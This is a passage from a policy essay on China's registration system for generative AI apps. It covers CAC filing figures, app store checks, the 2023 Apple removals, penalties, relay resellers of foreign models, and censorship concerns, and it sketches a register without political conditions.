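The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, treats models and wrapper apps differently. A company that offers its own model to the public must file it with the national office. A seller whose app directly calls a model that another company has filed only has to register the app with a local office. According to the CAC's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), companies had filed 1,245 services and sellers had registered 955 apps or functions by the end of October. Ten months earlier the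 totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled, which could mean that more sellers are complying or only that more apps exist.

If Calm Coach's seller launched in Shanghai, it would have to rent a model already filed with regulators and register the app with the city's office. It would also have to display the model's name and an official number in the app or on its product page. Chinese customers could therefore see which model the app used, something American customers usually can't do.

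The seller must also disclose who the service is for and what it is for. But the Measures don't require anyone to check whether customers use a relaxation app as a therapist, so a registered Calm Coach could do much the same harm as an unregistered one.

### What the stores must check

Since January 2023, Chinese app stores have had to verify the security assessment and filing of apps that generate or edit text, images, voices or video. This requirement comes from Article 13 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which calls the technology "deep synthesis". Stores must also reject, warn, suspend or delist apps that break the rules.

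Since September 1, 2025, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have also required app stores to ask each developer whether its app provides generative AI services. If it does, the store must check the developer's materials on how the app labels AI-generated content. This rule doesn't mention filing, but it helps with the older duty, because a store can't look for an app's filing until it knows that the app uses AI. If a developer lies about this, the store also has a simple reason to remove the app.

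Some app stores now require a registration number before they list a new app, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), a comparison of the Chinese and British registers. The CAC reported in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) that Huawei added a special check of filings and labels to its store during a government campaign that year. Huawei added this check more than three years after the duty to verify filings began, which suggests that it had not been checking very thoroughly before.

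### The removals of August 2023

On August 1, 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store. One of them, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth on the paid-app chart, according to Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. Apple told the developer of another, OpenCat, that the app was "associated with ChatGPT, which does not have requisite permit", Gizmodo reported. TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023) quotes a notice in which Apple attributed the removals to "orders by the Chinese government".

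The government removed more than 100 apps in a day by going through one company, without having to find any of the developers. By comparison, the FDA took about nine months to send 95 letters about weight-loss drugs, and the letters didn't take anything off sale.

The removals also included apps built on Chinese models. Spark, from the large Chinese company iFlytek, was removed with the rest but was back the next morning after what iFlytek described as an update. Nobody appears to have published what happened to the other apps, so it isn't clear how many of their developers obtained clearance, gave up or returned under another name.

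### Penalties for selling without clearance

Local offices have also pursued individual sellers. In 2024 the CAC's Chongqing branch summoned a studio that ran more than ten websites and ordered it to disable access to ChatGPT, which it had offered without a safety assessment. Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that authorities punished several such operators in the first half of that year.

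In November 2025 Shanghai's regulator told local app stores to take down 54 apps and penalised three sites that had refused to change, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025).

The penalties can be light. The CAC described two recent AI cases in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). In Sichuan, regulators ordered a company to take down a WeChat mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, because it lacked AI labels and the required security assessment. In Jiangsu, regulators warned a company that ran two websites that passed customers' questions to several AI models, also without an assessment. They ordered the company to correct the problem and discipline those responsible, but apparently did not fine it.

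The CAC did not publish either company's full name, so outsiders can't check whether the mini-program came back or the websites obtained clearance.

Sellers can face heavier penalties under other laws. In early 2026 China's market regulator fined a Shanghai company 62,692.70 yuan, about $9,000, for running a fake ChatGPT on WeChat, according to Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*. The company had misled customers into thinking they were paying for the official Chinese version. The regulator could have brought this unfair-competition case without a register of AI apps.

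### What the campaign totals count

Since 2025 the CAC has run a yearly campaign against AI misuse. The 2025 campaign began in April. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported the start of the next one on April 30, 2026. The CAC has published these totals:

| Phase | AI products acted on | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
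| First phase, April to June 2025 | More than 3,500 | More than 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 |
| First phase, reported July 6, 2026 | More than 14,000 | More than 6 million | More than 26,000 |
| Later phase, reported September 2, 2026 | More than 2,400 | More than 5.61 million | More than 49,000 |

The last row, from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), can't be a running total for the year because two of its figures are lower than July's.

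These figures all come from the regulator, and "acted on" does not necessarily mean removed. In July 2026 the CAC used the word *chuzhi*, which means "dealt with" and can cover anything from a warning to a shutdown. For 2025, CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) said regulators had "addressed issues with" the products, and MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) said they had "processed" them. The CAC has not published how many products were shut down, how many only received a warning, or how many later returned.

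The totals include websites, mini-programs and "agents" as well as apps, and some of the agents are chatbot characters on larger platforms. In June 2025 Shanghai reported taking down about 2,700 agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If the national total of 3,500 includes them, Shanghai's agents make up about three-quarters of it. Removing a character that someone made in a few minutes achieves much less than removing an established app.

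The campaigns also target very different violations, so their totals don't show how many products regulators acted on because they lacked clearance, or how many could have hurt someone. Shanghai's targets in 2025 included unregistered services and one-click tools that digitally undress people in images. The national targets in 2026 included distortions of classic literature and "digital swill", the regulator's term for AI-made content with muddled logic or harmful values.

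### Resold accounts

The market in "AI relay stations" is the clearest evidence of what survives under the registration system. A relay passes a customer's requests to AI models, often foreign ones, and charges in yuan. China's Ministry of State Security warned in Xinhua's *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026), published on June 8, that relays had spread rapidly and could let users get round restrictions on foreign models.

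China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) describes how illegal resellers work. An operator buys or registers ChatGPT and Claude accounts in bulk, connects them through a server abroad, and resells access for far less than the official price. Free software handles billing and customer accounts. One operator, who estimated startup costs at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700), had shared a single account among dozens of people in a day.

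These sellers evade two sets of controls. The Chinese government hasn't cleared the foreign models, and OpenAI has blocked API access from mainland China since July 2024. Pooled accounts also make it harder for the provider to tell who is using its model. A Chinese seller could build Calm Coach on a relay, and neither OpenAI nor the local CAC office would necessarily know it existed.

Arrests have had some effect. A Shanghai operator wrote in May 2026 that police had detained him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models. He closed his relay and said he could not refund his customers' balances. Another operator told China Newsweek that some competitors had shut down in a hurry after the news, and that suppliers had begun to demand an internet-services permit, which requires a registered company with at least 1 million yuan in capital. But the magazine found many advertisements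 for cheap relays on video platforms that year. Nobody appears to have counted the relays before and after the arrest.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), the first systematic audit of services that resell access to AI models, found that some didn't behave like the models they claimed to sell. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told China Newsweek that her group had tested more than 400 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code. These results give customers good reason to avoid relays, but they don't show how common unregistered apps are.

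### How many apps are unregistered?

No one seems to have independently measured how many AI apps operate in China without registering. The official count is only a hint, but 955 registered apps and functions is surprisingly few for a country of China's size, given that a search of Apple's and Google's stores for "face swap" alone found 420 apps. Registration may have kept many small sellers out of the Chinese market, or many may be selling without it.

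In the first phase of the 2026 campaign alone, the CAC dealt with more than six times as many products as there were entries on both its lists in October. Many of those products were presumably agents that didn't need their own registration, and others had broken a different rule. Still, many products that broke the rules were evidently reaching the public despite the clearance requirement.

A researcher could get a much better estimate by searching the Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo stores and WeChat for common terms such as "AI chat" and "AI counsellor". Registered apps must display a number, which the researcher could check against the official lists. Repeating the search every few months would show whether the unregistered apps were still available.

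### Apps made in China for foreign users

The Interim Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China. A developer in Shenzhen who sells an AI app only to Americans therefore doesn't need clearance under them, although other Chinese laws may apply.

This is a serious gap for people outside China. The disposable nudify apps that AI Forensics and WIRED investigated, for example, came from Chinese developers but reached customers abroad. Chinese regulators treat one-click undressing tools as a priority at home, but the registration system does little to protect people in other countries from tools made in China.

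### What a list makes possible

The main advantage of the Chinese system is that a store doesn't have to prove that an app is harmful. Testing a face-swap app takes several pictures and perhaps half an hour, but an employee can check a registration number and a developer's name against an official list in about a minute. An app without a number fails this check even if its description looks innocent.

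Clearance can also make relaunching more expensive. Calm Coach's seller could relaunch within days of a removal and lose only $20,000 in revenue. If it had to wait two months for a new registration, it would lose another $50,000, based on revenue of $300,000 a year. Each removal would then cost $70,000, more than the $60,000 a year that the forbidden use brings in. A seller certain of one removal a year would earn more by complying, even if nobody could collect a fine.

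But with a 20 percent chance of being caught, the expected cost is still only $14,000. The wait also does not affect a seller who relaunches without registering or moves to a website that no store checks.

### Delay, small developers and censorship

Honest developers have to wait too. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average time for filing a model to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Registering a wrapper app may be quicker, but no average seems to be public. A large company can pay its staff while it waits, whereas a student with a homework app may give up. The return of iFlytek's app after one day is weak evidence, from a single case, that big companies also find it easier to fix a problem.

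Users lose some privacy as well. The deep-synthesis rules require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity-card number. People who want to talk to a chatbot about depression may reasonably prefer to stay anonymous.

The most serious drawback of the registration system is political censorship. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that harms "the nation's image". A chatbot that spoke frankly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings would be very unlikely to be approved. An app store can then refuse it for lacking a registration number, without making a political judgment or knowing why the number is missing.

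Control over app stores has already limited which apps people in China can use. Global Voices' *Censorship and isolation as China bans thousands of mobile apps* (2024) reports that more than 60 percent of the world's 100 most popular apps, including WhatsApp and YouTube, were unavailable or inaccessible in Apple's Chinese store. Some companies may have chosen to stay out, but the government can require a registration number from every chatbot, and it can evidently exclude many other apps too.

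### A register without the censorship

Much of what is useful in China's system doesn't depend on judging what a chatbot says. A democratic government could require sellers of certain AI apps, such as those that give health advice or edit pictures of people, to register a verified identity, a contact address, the model they use and the app's stated purpose. It would automatically issue a number for each completed form. Stores would have to check the number, and sellers would have to show it on the product page with the model's name.

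This would have helped in several of the earlier cases. Illinois would know whom to call to a hearing, and the BBC could have found out who made My Baby Bunny. Model providers could look for sellers who falsely claimed to use their models. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 when OpenAI said it had revoked FoloToy's access. A public entry confirmed by OpenAI would have shown customers which company was right.

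A later government could add political conditions to the same register. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by letting officials refuse an entry only for a false identity or an incomplete form, and by requiring a court order to remove an entry. In the United States, the First Amendment would probably also bar a licence that depended on the opinions in a chatbot's output. These protections would make the register slower to use against bad sellers, and a future legislature could repeal most of them. They are still worth having, because without limits on refusal officials would have far more power than they need to find a seller.

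A dishonest seller could also register Calm Coach as a relaxation app or use someone else's name. The register would work mainly through app stores, and the nudify sites would have no reason to register. Article 20 of the Interim Measures lets the CAC ask other agencies to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. A country without a website-blocking system comparable to China's would still need hosts and payment companies to act against the nudify sites.
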